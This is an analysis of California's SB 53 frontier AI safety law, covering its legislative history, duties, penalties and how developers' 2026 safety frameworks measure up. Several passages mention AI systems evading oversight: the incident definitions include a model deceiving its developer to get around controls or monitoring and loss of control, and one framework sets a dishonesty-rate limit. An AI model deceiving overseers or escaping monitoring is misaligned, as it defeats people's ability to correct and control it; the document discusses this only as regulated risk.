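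Anthropic was the only frontier developer that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed as a supporter. In its letter, which the committee reproduced, the company wrote that the bill applied "trust but verify" through disclosure, rather than through the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. This stretches the phrase, since disclosure only gives outsiders claims to check. Anthropic argued more convincingly that, without a law, companies with increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to keep up with rivals. It did not ask in the letter for the liability rule it had proposed in 2024 to deter weak protocols.

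Neither analysis lists OpenAI or Meta, which had both opposed SB 1047, as a supporter or opponent. The two companies were not necessarily neutral, because companies often leave public opposition to trade associations.

In September, CalChamber, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet thanked Wiener for the amendments but still opposed the bill unless he changed it further. They wanted 60 days to correct violations, more protection for trade secrets and a clear statement that developers were not responsible for models that others had substantially modified. The Chamber of Progress, another industry group, opposed the bill outright. In its July letter, it criticized a $100 million threshold for computing costs that was in SB 1047 but not in SB 53.

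The bill's sponsors, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, had never made audits central to their case. In July the Secure AI Project and its allies listed four Working Group recommendations that the bill carried out, on safety protocols, test results, incident reports and whistleblowers. They described the burden on large companies as "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". That was a useful argument for passing the bill, but it also suggests they expected the bill to preserve existing practice more than improve it. All three groups remained sponsors after the cuts, and Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) celebrated the result as the end of a years-long campaign.

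### The final votes and Newsom's reasons

Because the September amendments were extensive, the bill returned to the privacy committee on 11 September. The chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, allowed two witnesses on each side two minutes apiece (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). The committee approved the bill 12 to 1 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *Assembly Committee Rollcalls*, 2025).

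The Assembly passed it the next day by 59 votes to 7, according to FastDemocracy's copy of the legislative record. An analysis by the Senate Office of Floor Analyses gives 45 to 7, probably an early count, since the roll call was not yet available. On 13 September the Senate agreed to the amended text by 29 to 8 (California State Senate, *Senate Daily Summary*, 2025). The public had only eight days between the last amendments and this vote to study the final text.

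SB 53 received eleven more votes in the Assembly than SB 1047, but one fewer in the Senate. SB 53's totals in both chambers were large enough to override a veto.

Newsom signed the bill on 29 September. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), he called the Working Group's report a "roadmap" for balancing innovation with public safety. He wanted California to offer a model for others while the United States had no comprehensive federal AI policy. He wrote that if Congress adopted standards at least as protective as California's, the state should align its rules with them to spare businesses duplicate requirements. He welcomed a provision that lets developers meet the state's incident-reporting duties by following equivalent federal rules.

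The message also said Californians could have "greater confidence" in how companies developed frontier models. It did not mention that the audits had been dropped, explain who would check the companies' claims or return to Newsom's earlier worry about a false sense of security. The Working Group's three leaders were more careful, saying that the law "moves us towards" their principles in the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

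### A necessary compromise or a loss of checks

The bill might not have become law without the cuts. The governor had vetoed the previous bill, and Wiener thanked him at the signing for "working with us to refine the legislation", so his office evidently helped shape the final text. New York offers some support for this view. Its legislature had passed the RAISE Act, a similar bill with a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and penalties of up to $30 million for repeat offences, but in September 2025 the bill was still awaiting the governor's decision. In both states, a governor's signature was harder to win than a legislative majority. An imperfect law also creates duties that legislators can strengthen later, whereas a second veto would have left California with voluntary promises.

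But the Working Group had supported trusting developers only if others could check them, and had called third-party assessment essential. Five of the seven changes in the table weakened those checks. Without an auditor, much of the checking falls to state employees. The Senate Office of Floor Analyses reported that California's Department of Justice expected to need about $2 million a year for eight staff, including lawyers, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, and for outside consultants. Such a team could notice a missing document, but would probably struggle to tell whether a company had tested a model as thoroughly as it claimed.

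The case for compromise is fairly convincing for the bill as a whole, but less so for each cut. It is strongest for the audits, which would not have started until 2030 and would have checked only whether developers kept their own promises. Dropping them made no difference for the first four years, and legislators had time to restore them. Protecting contractors and requiring reports of stolen weights would have helped from the first day and burdened honest companies little, and the trade associations had themselves suggested a way to keep contractors covered. Nothing in the committee's analyses or the signing message shows that Newsom would have vetoed a bill that kept these provisions.

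## What SB 53 requires and what it leaves to the developer

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) was sixteen pages long after the September cuts. It has firm rules on what a developer must publish and when, and on what it must report to the state, but hardly any on how safe the developer's models must be.

### Which developers the law covers

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later training as well as the first run. If a company uses 0.8 × 10^26 operations to build a model and another 0.3 × 10^26 to improve it, the model is a frontier model because the total is 1.1 × 10^26. A company that adapts somebody else's model probably counts only the operations it used itself, because the definition refers to computing power that "the person has used". Most businesses that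 build on a frontier model would therefore stay outside the law.

A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Only large developers have to publish a framework. The others must still publish a short report on each new model, report critical safety incidents, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk and follow the whistleblower rules.

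In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) questioned whether the cost and number of computations should decide which systems to regulate. A year later, the legislature kept the computing threshold but dropped the $100 million cost test, so SB 53 relies more heavily than SB 1047 did on computing power to decide what counts as a frontier model. As computing gets cheaper, more models will cross the threshold. The legislature postponed dealing with Newsom's worry about small, dangerous models. In the law's opening findings, it acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

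Outsiders may not be able to tell which companies the law covers, because coverage depends on how much computing power a developer has used. Developers don't have to publish that figure, and many treat it as confidential. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from the legal research institute LawAI, identified only two publicly known frontier developers as of 26 January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and listed only OpenAI as a large one.

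### The duty to publish a framework and follow it

The law's most important sentence, in section 22757.12(a) of the Business and Professions Code, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework that "describes how" the developer "approaches" ten topics.

SB 53 strictly requires the company to write a document, put it into practice, comply with it, and post it where people will find it. The requirement for the document's content is much looser. The words "describes how" and "approaches" call for an account of the company's method, whatever that method is. A candid description of poor protections would not have satisfied SB 1047's duty of reasonable care.

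| Topic | What the framework must describe | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Standards | How the developer incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices | Which standards to use and how closely to follow them |
| 2. Thresholds | How it defines and assesses the thresholds for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | The tests, the numbers and whether to have several tiers |
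| 3. Safeguards | How it applies safeguards in light of those assessments | Which safeguards, and how strong |
| 4. Decisions to release or use | How it reviews the assessments and the adequacy of safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house | Who decides, and what counts as adequate |
| 5. Outside assessors | How it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards | Whom to invite, for how long and with what access |
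| 6. Updates | What triggers a revision of the framework, and when a modified model needs a new public report | The triggers, and how much modification is "substantial" |
| 7. Security | How it protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders | Which attackers to prepare for, and at what cost |
| 8. Incidents | How it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents | How closely to monitor, and what to do first |
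| 9. Internal governance | How it makes sure that staff carry out these processes | Who is responsible, and what powers they have |
| 10. Internal use | How it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including models that get around oversight | The controls, and how much risk to accept |

The list is useful because a company can no longer keep quiet about a listed subject it finds awkward. Before the law, for instance, nothing required a developer to discuss the risks of models that only its own staff used. Under the sixth topic, a developer chooses its own safety measures and also defines when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

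It is less clear whether a company could address a topic by writing that it does nothing, such as "We do not use third parties" on the topic of outside assessors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as making developers explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, and the word "whether" suggests that such an answer would be enough. But the law defines a framework as a set of protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and it instructs courts to interpret its provisions liberally to achieve its purposes. A page stating that a company had no thresholds and no safeguards would hardly fit that definition. The law therefore probably sets a minimum, but one low enough that a serious developer would easily meet it with a lax threshold.

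Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 also does not require commitments specific enough for an outsider to check. If a company promises two outside teams ten days each with a model and gives one team only three, it has broken its framework. If the framework says only "We involve outside experts where we judge it appropriate", the Attorney General would struggle to show a breach. The law therefore gives a cautious legal department a reason to prefer the vaguer wording, and readers may not notice that it promises less. Other pressures, such as customers and employees who want firm commitments, favor specific wording, but they existed before the law.

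SB 53 overrides any city or county rule adopted on or after January 1, 2025 that specifically addresses how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where several of these companies have offices, therefore could not set its own risk threshold for them.

### Reviewing and changing the framework

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". The developer decides which updates are appropriate and may conclude that none are needed.

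If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 is stricter on this point than SB 1047, which would have set the same deadline without requiring a justification. Readers can compare the old and new versions and see the company's stated reason for the change.

But the law does not require the reason to be a good one. A developer could write that it had lowered its security requirements because they were slowing its research, and that would count as a justification. The law does not forbid changes that weaken a framework, and nobody has to approve them. The 30 days run from the change itself, so a new rule can govern a company's decisions for up to a month before anyone outside learns of it.

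### Public reports on new models

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Deploying a model means making it available to others, so a model that a company keeps for its own use does not need a report. Giving others access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment either.

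For all frontier developers, the report must contain:

- the developer's website and a way for people to contact it;
- the model's release date;
- the languages it supports and the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images;
- its intended uses;
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

Large developers must also publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to fulfil their framework. Developers may put all this in a system card, the longer document that most of them already issue with a new model.

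Newsom wanted a law that distinguishes risky settings from harmless ones, and SB 53 comes closest to this in requiring developers to state a model's intended uses and restrictions. A developer might state that its model is for general office work and that its terms forbid use in weapons research. The statement informs hospitals, schools and other buyers, but the law attaches no further duty to it, so a developer has the same duties whether it intends its model for controlling power stations or writing poems.

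The assessment results have no legal effect of their own. A company may report that a model has crossed the company's threshold for help with biological weapons and release the model the same day, as long as the company's framework permits that. SB 1047 would have prohibited release if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank, pointed out that SB 53 has no such prohibition, while the version of New York's RAISE Act then awaiting the governor's decision had a similar one. By October 2026, New York and Illinois had both enacted frontier AI laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, described them as legislation "around transparency, safety frameworks, and incident reporting".

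### Redactions and false statements

A developer may redact the documents it publishes when necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Some redaction is sensible, because a detailed account of how a company tests whether its model can help with nerve agents may give readers information about those weapons. But the developer first decides what needs to be redacted, and a redaction can hide an important figure, such as the score at which a model counts as dangerous. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have demanded the full protocol at any time. SB 53 gives no official that express right, so the Attorney General would have to rely on general powers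 of investigation. Developers must keep the full text, however, so the evidence will still exist if a case comes to court.

The law also forbids every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks. It seems to extend to interviews, blog posts and testimony, because it is not limited to the documents the law requires.

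An exception covers statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. If a company announces that its model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons, and a university laboratory later shows that it does, the company's statement must meet both conditions for the exception to apply.

If the company had tested the model competently but missed something, the exception would protect it. If its chief executive sincerely believed the claim but had never opened the biology team's report contradicting it, the statement would be in good faith but probably not reasonable. If the chief executive had read the report, the statement would not be in good faith either.

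A court may have to examine the testing behind a claim to decide whether the claim was reasonable. Unlike the duty to follow a framework, the ban on false statements could therefore bring the quality of a company's safety work before a judge, but only for the claims the company chooses to make. A developer that advertises "industry-leading safeguards" takes a risk that a developer with the same safeguards avoids by not making the claim.

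### Confidential reports to the state

Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use only internally. They must do this every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that they choose and communicate in writing. In September 2025 the trade associations complained to the committee that quarterly reporting was unnecessary, although the bill already contained this alternative. A developer could probably choose to report twice a year, but reporting once every five years would be hard to call reasonable.

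The duty covers only assessments the company has made. A company that has made none has nothing to summarise, though it would be in breach if its framework had promised an assessment. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and within the office only staff with a specific need to know may read them. The law lets the office and the Attorney General pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. It does not expressly permit this for the internal-use summaries, so it is uncertain how the Attorney General would learn of a broken promise that a summary revealed.

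The office also receives reports of critical safety incidents, of which there are four kinds:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without authority, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

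A frontier developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The report can be short, but it must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether the incident was connected with internal use. The office must review developers' reports. Members of the public may also file reports, but the office does not have to review them. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the web page of Cal OES's cybersecurity unit, links to a secure portal for both incident reports and internal-use summaries.

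The deadlines are fixed, but the developer makes the first decision on whether an event qualifies. This is usually a question of fact when someone has died, but deception by a model requires a judgement about how much the risk has increased, which often only the company's own researchers will be able to make.

LawAI pointed out that the office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour after a report. Its role is to collect the information and pass it on. The office may also accept federal reporting rules in place of California's if they are at least equivalent. A developer that declares it will follow the federal rules breaks California law if it violates them.

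### What employees may report

Employees can check a company's statements against what they see at work, and SB 53 protects some of them when they report what they find. These "covered employees" are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable colleague that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law's disclosure rules.

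It is unclear which employees the whistleblower rules protect. As LawAI explained, these rules use a slightly wider definition of a critical safety incident, in which a theft of weights counts even if it leads only to loss of property. Anyone who works on information security is in some sense responsible for preventing such a theft, so the rules might protect a large part of a company's staff. On a narrow reading, they protect only the few people who work on catastrophic risk. The Future of Privacy Forum described the protection as covering contractors, but the statute mentions only employees.

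Employees outside the group are still covered by California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a breach of the law to the authorities. Since January 2026, that has included breaches of SB 53. An engineer who does not work on safety is therefore protected if they tell the authorities that the company skipped a test its framework required.

A developer that writes a vague framework also reduces what its staff can safely tell the state. If a developer promises in its framework to have an outside test done before each release, any employee can safely report that no test took place. Without that promise, there is no breach to report, and only a covered employee may warn the state, provided that the danger is catastrophic. LawAI observed that a danger to 49 people would not meet the definition of catastrophic risk.

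Large developers must run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. They must update the person who made the report every month and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, excluding anyone the report accuses. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but winning a retaliation case requires reasonable cause for that belief, which is harder to show. An employee who reports an honest but poorly founded fear could therefore have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and dismisses them.

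An employee who sues must show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Judges can order a company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees into silence.

Critics still found the remedies weak. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which LawAI called "meagre" for companies of this size. LawAI expected the employee's own lawsuit to deter companies more, because it could bring damages. But Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argued that the new provisions do not provide for compensatory or punitive damages and that people will have to litigate over what they can recover. The text gives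 some support to each view. It mentions only court orders and lawyers' fees, but adds these to the remedies in other laws, which leaves it unclear what an employee who risks a career by reporting could recover. The San Francisco Public Press objected that the law's dense language gives a misleading impression of broad protection.

### Penalties and the state's own reports

A large developer can face a civil penalty for any of four failures:

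- it does not publish or send a document that the law requires, or the document does not comply with the law;
- it makes a prohibited false or misleading statement;
- it does not report a critical safety incident;
- it does not comply with its own framework.

SB 53 sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The law does not explain how to count violations. If a developer promises weekly security checks and misses ten, it may have committed one violation or ten, so the maximum penalty could be $1 million or $10 million.

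SB 53's penalties apply only to large developers. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue must report a critical safety incident, but SB 53 sets no penalty if it fails to. Other California laws, such as the general rules against unlawful business practices, might apply in some of these cases.

SB 53 punishes breaches of its publication and framework duties only with the fine. It omits the damages and court orders that SB 1047 would have allowed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called this "much more lenient". The difference is greatest before a release. Under SB 53, the state can seek a penalty if the release breaks the company's framework, but it would need to rely on another law to stop the release.

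From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on critical safety incidents, and the Attorney General must produce one on whistleblowers' reports. Both must combine the information and remove names. With so few frontier developers, it will be difficult to do this and keep the reports informative. If there are two incidents in a year, a reader who follows the news could easily guess which companies were involved, so the office may leave out most of the detail.

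The Department of Technology must recommend by the same date whether to change the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer." It has to consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify this. Its recommendations go to the legislature, which does not have to adopt them.

None of the three reports has to assess whether the companies' frameworks are adequate. The department must advise on which companies the law should cover, but no agency has to advise on what those companies should be required to do. The Working Group had wanted the state to use disclosures to decide whether stronger rules were necessary. SB 53 requires the disclosures but leaves that decision to any legislators who choose to take it up.

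### Three developers under both bills

Suppose that developers A, B and C each have $2 billion in revenue and each spent $200 million training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Both bills would cover all three. Each developer runs the biology exercise from the earlier example and finds that graduates pass 2.25 times as often with its model as with a search engine.

Developer A's framework sets the threshold for a dangerous model at a ratio of three. A publishes the framework, runs the exercise as promised, reports the result truthfully and releases the model without filters. A has not broken SB 53. The Attorney General may think three is a reckless threshold, but the law required A only to describe how it defines its thresholds, which A did.

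A might have violated SB 1047 because its protocol fell short of reasonable care, and B's lower threshold could have been used as evidence of that. A might also have violated it because releasing the model posed an unreasonable risk. The Attorney General would have had to prove the case. A could have argued that a written exercise is poor evidence of what amateurs can do in a laboratory, and a court might have agreed.

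Developer B sets its threshold at two. In its framework, B also commits to installing filters on any model that crosses the threshold, then having outside testers spend two weeks trying to get past them before release. A model crosses the threshold and B installs the filters, but it releases the model without the outside test because a competitor is about to launch a similar product. B has violated SB 53 by not following its own framework, and it faces a penalty of up to $1 million. If B claims in its transparency report that outsiders tested the filters, that is a second violation.

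B would also have violated SB 1047, which would have required developers to make sure that staff implemented their protocols as written. The maximum fine for a first violation would have been $20 million (10% of the training cost), but only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent danger to the public. Without either, the Attorney General could still have asked a court to order the test.

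The public is probably safer with B's model, which has filters, than with A's, which has none. Yet only B has broken SB 53. Supporters of the law could reply that people need to be able to rely on what companies publish, and that B, unlike A, deceived them. They could add that A's threshold is now public, so journalists, customers and legislators can ask why it is higher than B's. Both points are fair, but until somebody acts on that information, A has a framework that is cheaper to follow and has not broken the law.

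Developer C starts with the same framework as B. On 1 March, after seeing the result of the exercise, C raises its threshold from two to three and deletes the outside test. It releases the model without filters on 10 March and publishes the new framework with a justification on 30 March, one day before the deadline.

C has probably not broken SB 53, as long as it followed the procedure for updates in its old framework. The Attorney General could argue that until 30 March the only framework C had published was the old one, and that C released the model in breach of it. The wording partly supports this, since a developer must publish and comply with the same document. But the 30-day period makes little sense unless a developer may change its framework first and publish it afterwards. C could have avoided the argument by publishing the new version on 9 March.

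The justification poses a greater legal risk to C. If C writes that new scientific evidence supports the higher threshold, but its internal messages show that it only wanted to meet a launch date, it may have made a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. If it instead admits that competitors have released similar models and that it does not want to fall behind, the state has no grounds to sue.

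SB 1047 would also have let C change its protocol, but the new version would have had to meet the same standard of care as the old one, and the prohibition on release did not depend on the protocol. C might therefore have violated SB 1047 for the same reasons as A. The evidence against C would have been stronger, because C had thought two was the right threshold until its own model crossed it, while A could say it had always believed in a threshold of three.

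SB 53 holds a developer to a promise until the developer withdraws it by publishing the change and giving a reason. B could have avoided its penalty by doing this, as C did.

### Why the finding on due care creates no duty

In the last of SB 53's opening findings, the legislature states that the act aims to increase transparency, but that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. Cal OES repeats this statement on the web page where developers file their reports. Due care means much the same as the reasonable care that SB 1047 would have required.

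The finding, however, does not impose a duty on developers. It appears in section 1 of the act, where the legislature explains why it is passing the law, and it only describes what safety depends on. The provisions that section 2 adds to the Business and Professions Code set out what a developer "shall" do, and none of the four failures that lead to a penalty is a failure to take due care. A court may use findings to interpret an unclear provision, so this one might help the Attorney General argue that an almost empty framework does not count as a framework, but a court cannot use it to add a duty that the provisions leave out.

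Developers still owe a duty of care under California's ordinary law of negligence, because SB 53's duties add to those under other laws and do not relieve anyone of them. If an amateur used A's model to cause an outbreak, the victims could sue A, and A's having followed its framework would not by itself defeat the claim. But a claim could be brought only after someone had been hurt, and the victims would have to prove that A had been careless and that its carelessness had contributed to their injuries.

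## What developers published in 2026 and whether they can be held to it

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to publish a framework for SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, followed at the end of that month. Google DeepMind and Meta updated their safety frameworks in April 2026. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a new document explaining how it met California's law and the European Union's code of practice for AI models. Before then, critics judged OpenAI by its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, and this led to the first public dispute over compliance with SB 53.

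### Thresholds in words and in numbers

SB 53 leaves developers to choose their own danger thresholds, and most describe theirs in words. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares these descriptions, and the table is based on its account for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

| Company | Document | What triggers safeguards or blocks release | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
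| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework, updated March 2026 | Two tiers of ability for each of four risks. For cyberattacks, the first is meaningful help and the second is fully autonomous operations | Mostly none |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control | None in the tiers |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | Critical Capability Levels, with alert thresholds set slightly below them | None |
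| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, April 2026 | "High" if releasing the model could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, "critical" if developing it further could | Test scores for some cyber risks, none for chemical and biological ones |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, December 2025, replaced June 2026 | December: two test scores. June: xAI's judgement that the risk is acceptable | Two in December, none in the June rule for release |

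OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* calls its cyber tiers "measurable thresholds", but a model reaches the second tier if it gives small organisations "substantial capability uplift". Two careful testers could disagree about whether a model does that, and an outsider would have no score to show which of them was right.

Companies have a good reason to avoid numerical thresholds. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that these tests were too weak to prove the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A threshold set two years earlier could easily have been based on the wrong test.

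A developer can handle this uncertainty by treating a model as dangerous whenever it cannot rule the danger out. OpenAI's document mentions that the company has done this "out of an abundance of caution" but contains no promise to do so again.

The numerical limits in xAI (2025) show that a precise promise is useful even when it is weak. xAI promised to release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The model's dishonesty rate also had to be below half on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. The second limit is very lax, since a model that lied in 49 cases out of 100 would pass. But the Attorney General could check either limit. If xAI asked a model 400 restricted questions and it answered 30, releasing it would break the framework, which allows at most 19.

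The replacement, in effect since 30 June (xAI, 2026), allows the company to proceed if it determines that the risks are "acceptable", considering the scale and probability of harm and the strength of its safeguards. Under this test, the same 30 answers might or might not be acceptable. To win a case, the state would probably have to show that xAI never made the judgement or lied about it.

The June text makes xAI's rule for release much harder to check, but it is stronger in other ways. It adds harmful manipulation to the dangers covered and names state-sponsored hackers among the attackers that xAI's security must resist, while the December text promised protection only against "a motivated non-state actor". It also acknowledges that frontier models can already give attackers meaningful help, whereas in December xAI had judged its models less capable at hacking than a human professional.

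Two sentences on acceptable risk in xAI's June document also appear word for word in OpenAI's document from a month earlier. Both companies write that they review "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". OpenAI then describes its tiers, but xAI's section on acceptable risk gives none. The companies may have drawn on a common source. A reader could assume from the shared wording that the two promises are equally specific.

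### Who approves a release, and who can change the rules

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's abilities and safeguards and recommends whether to release it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) leaves the final decision to the company's leaders, who can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. The newer document refers back to the same arrangements. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the group. The institute also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release without the agreement of senior executives.

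xAI's rule for release does not name the person or group that determines whether a risk is acceptable. Anthropic's voluntary policy provides for outside experts to review its risk reports in some circumstances and publish their assessment, which is more scrutiny than SB 53 requires. Anthropic said in February that its current models did not yet require this review, though it was running pilots. The reviewers would examine the company's decision without making it themselves.

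The companies can also rewrite their documents quite freely. At OpenAI, senior safety, security and legal staff may propose changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, and the legal department oversees them. Material changes go to a board committee "for oversight", and OpenAI promises to publish them with reasons within 30 days, the longest delay that SB 53 allows. xAI warns that it expects "significant changes" as its models improve. Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its voluntary policy on 24 February 2026 and had reached version 3.2 by 29 April.

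Frequent revision can be a good sign, because a company that never changed its plan would be ignoring what it learned from new models. But the people under commercial pressure to release a model also control the rules for releasing it, and can loosen those rules while under that pressure.

### Legal documents beside voluntary ones

Anthropic and OpenAI each have two sets of promises. When Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, it said it would use this document to comply with SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its older *Responsible Scaling Policy* would remain voluntary and describe what it thought best practice should be. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* leaves any additional legal requirements to "separate documents". OpenAI made a similar division in May 2026, keeping its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law.

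The legal documents cover smaller disasters than the voluntary ones, as well as some extra risks. But OpenAI's legal document contains fewer definite instructions than its voluntary one, as this comparison shows.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
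| Harmful manipulation | Outside the framework | Covered, with an approach still "exploratory" |
| A model that can attack many well-defended systems on its own | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No express duty to halt development |
| A model at the next cyber level down | Safeguards against misuse and against the model itself acting harmfully, in stated circumstances | "Appropriate" safeguards |
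| Weaker safeguards because a rival has released a dangerous model | Only under three published conditions | No separate rule |

If SB 53 binds OpenAI only to the second document, the company could continue developing a model that had reached the highest cyber level without violating the law. It would be breaking a voluntary promise, but the Attorney General could not seek a penalty for that alone.

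The Attorney General could argue that the law applies to both documents. SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and OpenAI's older document plainly contains such protocols. OpenAI also writes that the two documents "together describe" its practices, and the newer one relies on the older one for details of who approves a release. A court might therefore treat at least those details as part of the framework that SB 53 requires. OpenAI would reply that the law requires one published framework and that it has clearly identified which document that is. OpenAI's reading seems better for most of the older document, though these sources report no court ruling on the question.

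A company that keeps its voluntary safety policy separate from the framework SB 53 requires can still be liable for what it writes in the voluntary policy. The law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies wherever the statement appears, so Anthropic would risk liability if it claimed to follow its Responsible Scaling Policy while ignoring it. It could, however, announce that it was withdrawing a promise in that policy, and SB 53 would not require it to justify the change.

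OpenAI uses the Frontier Governance Framework as its whole framework in California, but as a public summary of its framework under the European code. A fuller European text presumably exists, and Californians cannot hold the company to details in it that they have not seen.

### The promises to pause

Anthropic's voluntary policy originally committed it to stronger safeguards as its models became more capable, and to holding back if it could not provide them. The February 2026 version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. It also introduced a public safety roadmap whose goals are explicitly not "hard commitments", though Anthropic promised to grade its own progress towards them.

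Anthropic gave three reasons: its danger thresholds had proved ambiguous, governments had done less than it had hoped, and some of the highest safeguards might be impossible for one company. On the last point, it cited a finding by RAND, a research organisation, that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. This is a fair reason not to promise such security, but a weaker reason to continue building models that would need it.

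In December, Anthropic had said that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models improved or competition grew. When it abandoned this one, it published a long explanation. But it had placed the promise outside its legal framework two months earlier, so the law had little to do with that openness. An earlier change was harder to spot. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the company's page of past versions did not highlight a change to one of its first promises, although a marked-up copy linked from that page did discuss it.

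The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached danger limits. Some had made the promise depend on what competitors did. Members of the institute's review panel complained of a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments replaced it with anything durable.

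OpenAI has weakened its safety commitments but not dropped them. Its Preparedness Framework still requires the company to halt development at the highest danger level until it has worked out suitable safeguards. The framework also lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly and remain more protective than the competitor.

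Conditions of this kind are understandable, because if the most careful company stops alone, a less careful one may take its place and the world may be no safer. The Institute noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all expressed support for the option of a joint slowdown or pause. None had agreed to go first, and they had not said what would trigger a pause or who would judge whether the conditions were met. If five companies each promised to stop if the other four did, they could all keep their promises without any of them stopping.

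### How an outside panel graded the frameworks

For its index, the Institute collected public documents and answers to a company survey up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. The four indicators for safety frameworks cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs the process. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the Institute averaged the grades. The highest possible score is 4.3.

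| Company | Framework graded | Framework grade | Overall grade | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Compliance framework and Responsible Scaling Policy | B- | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | C+ | C | 2.28 |
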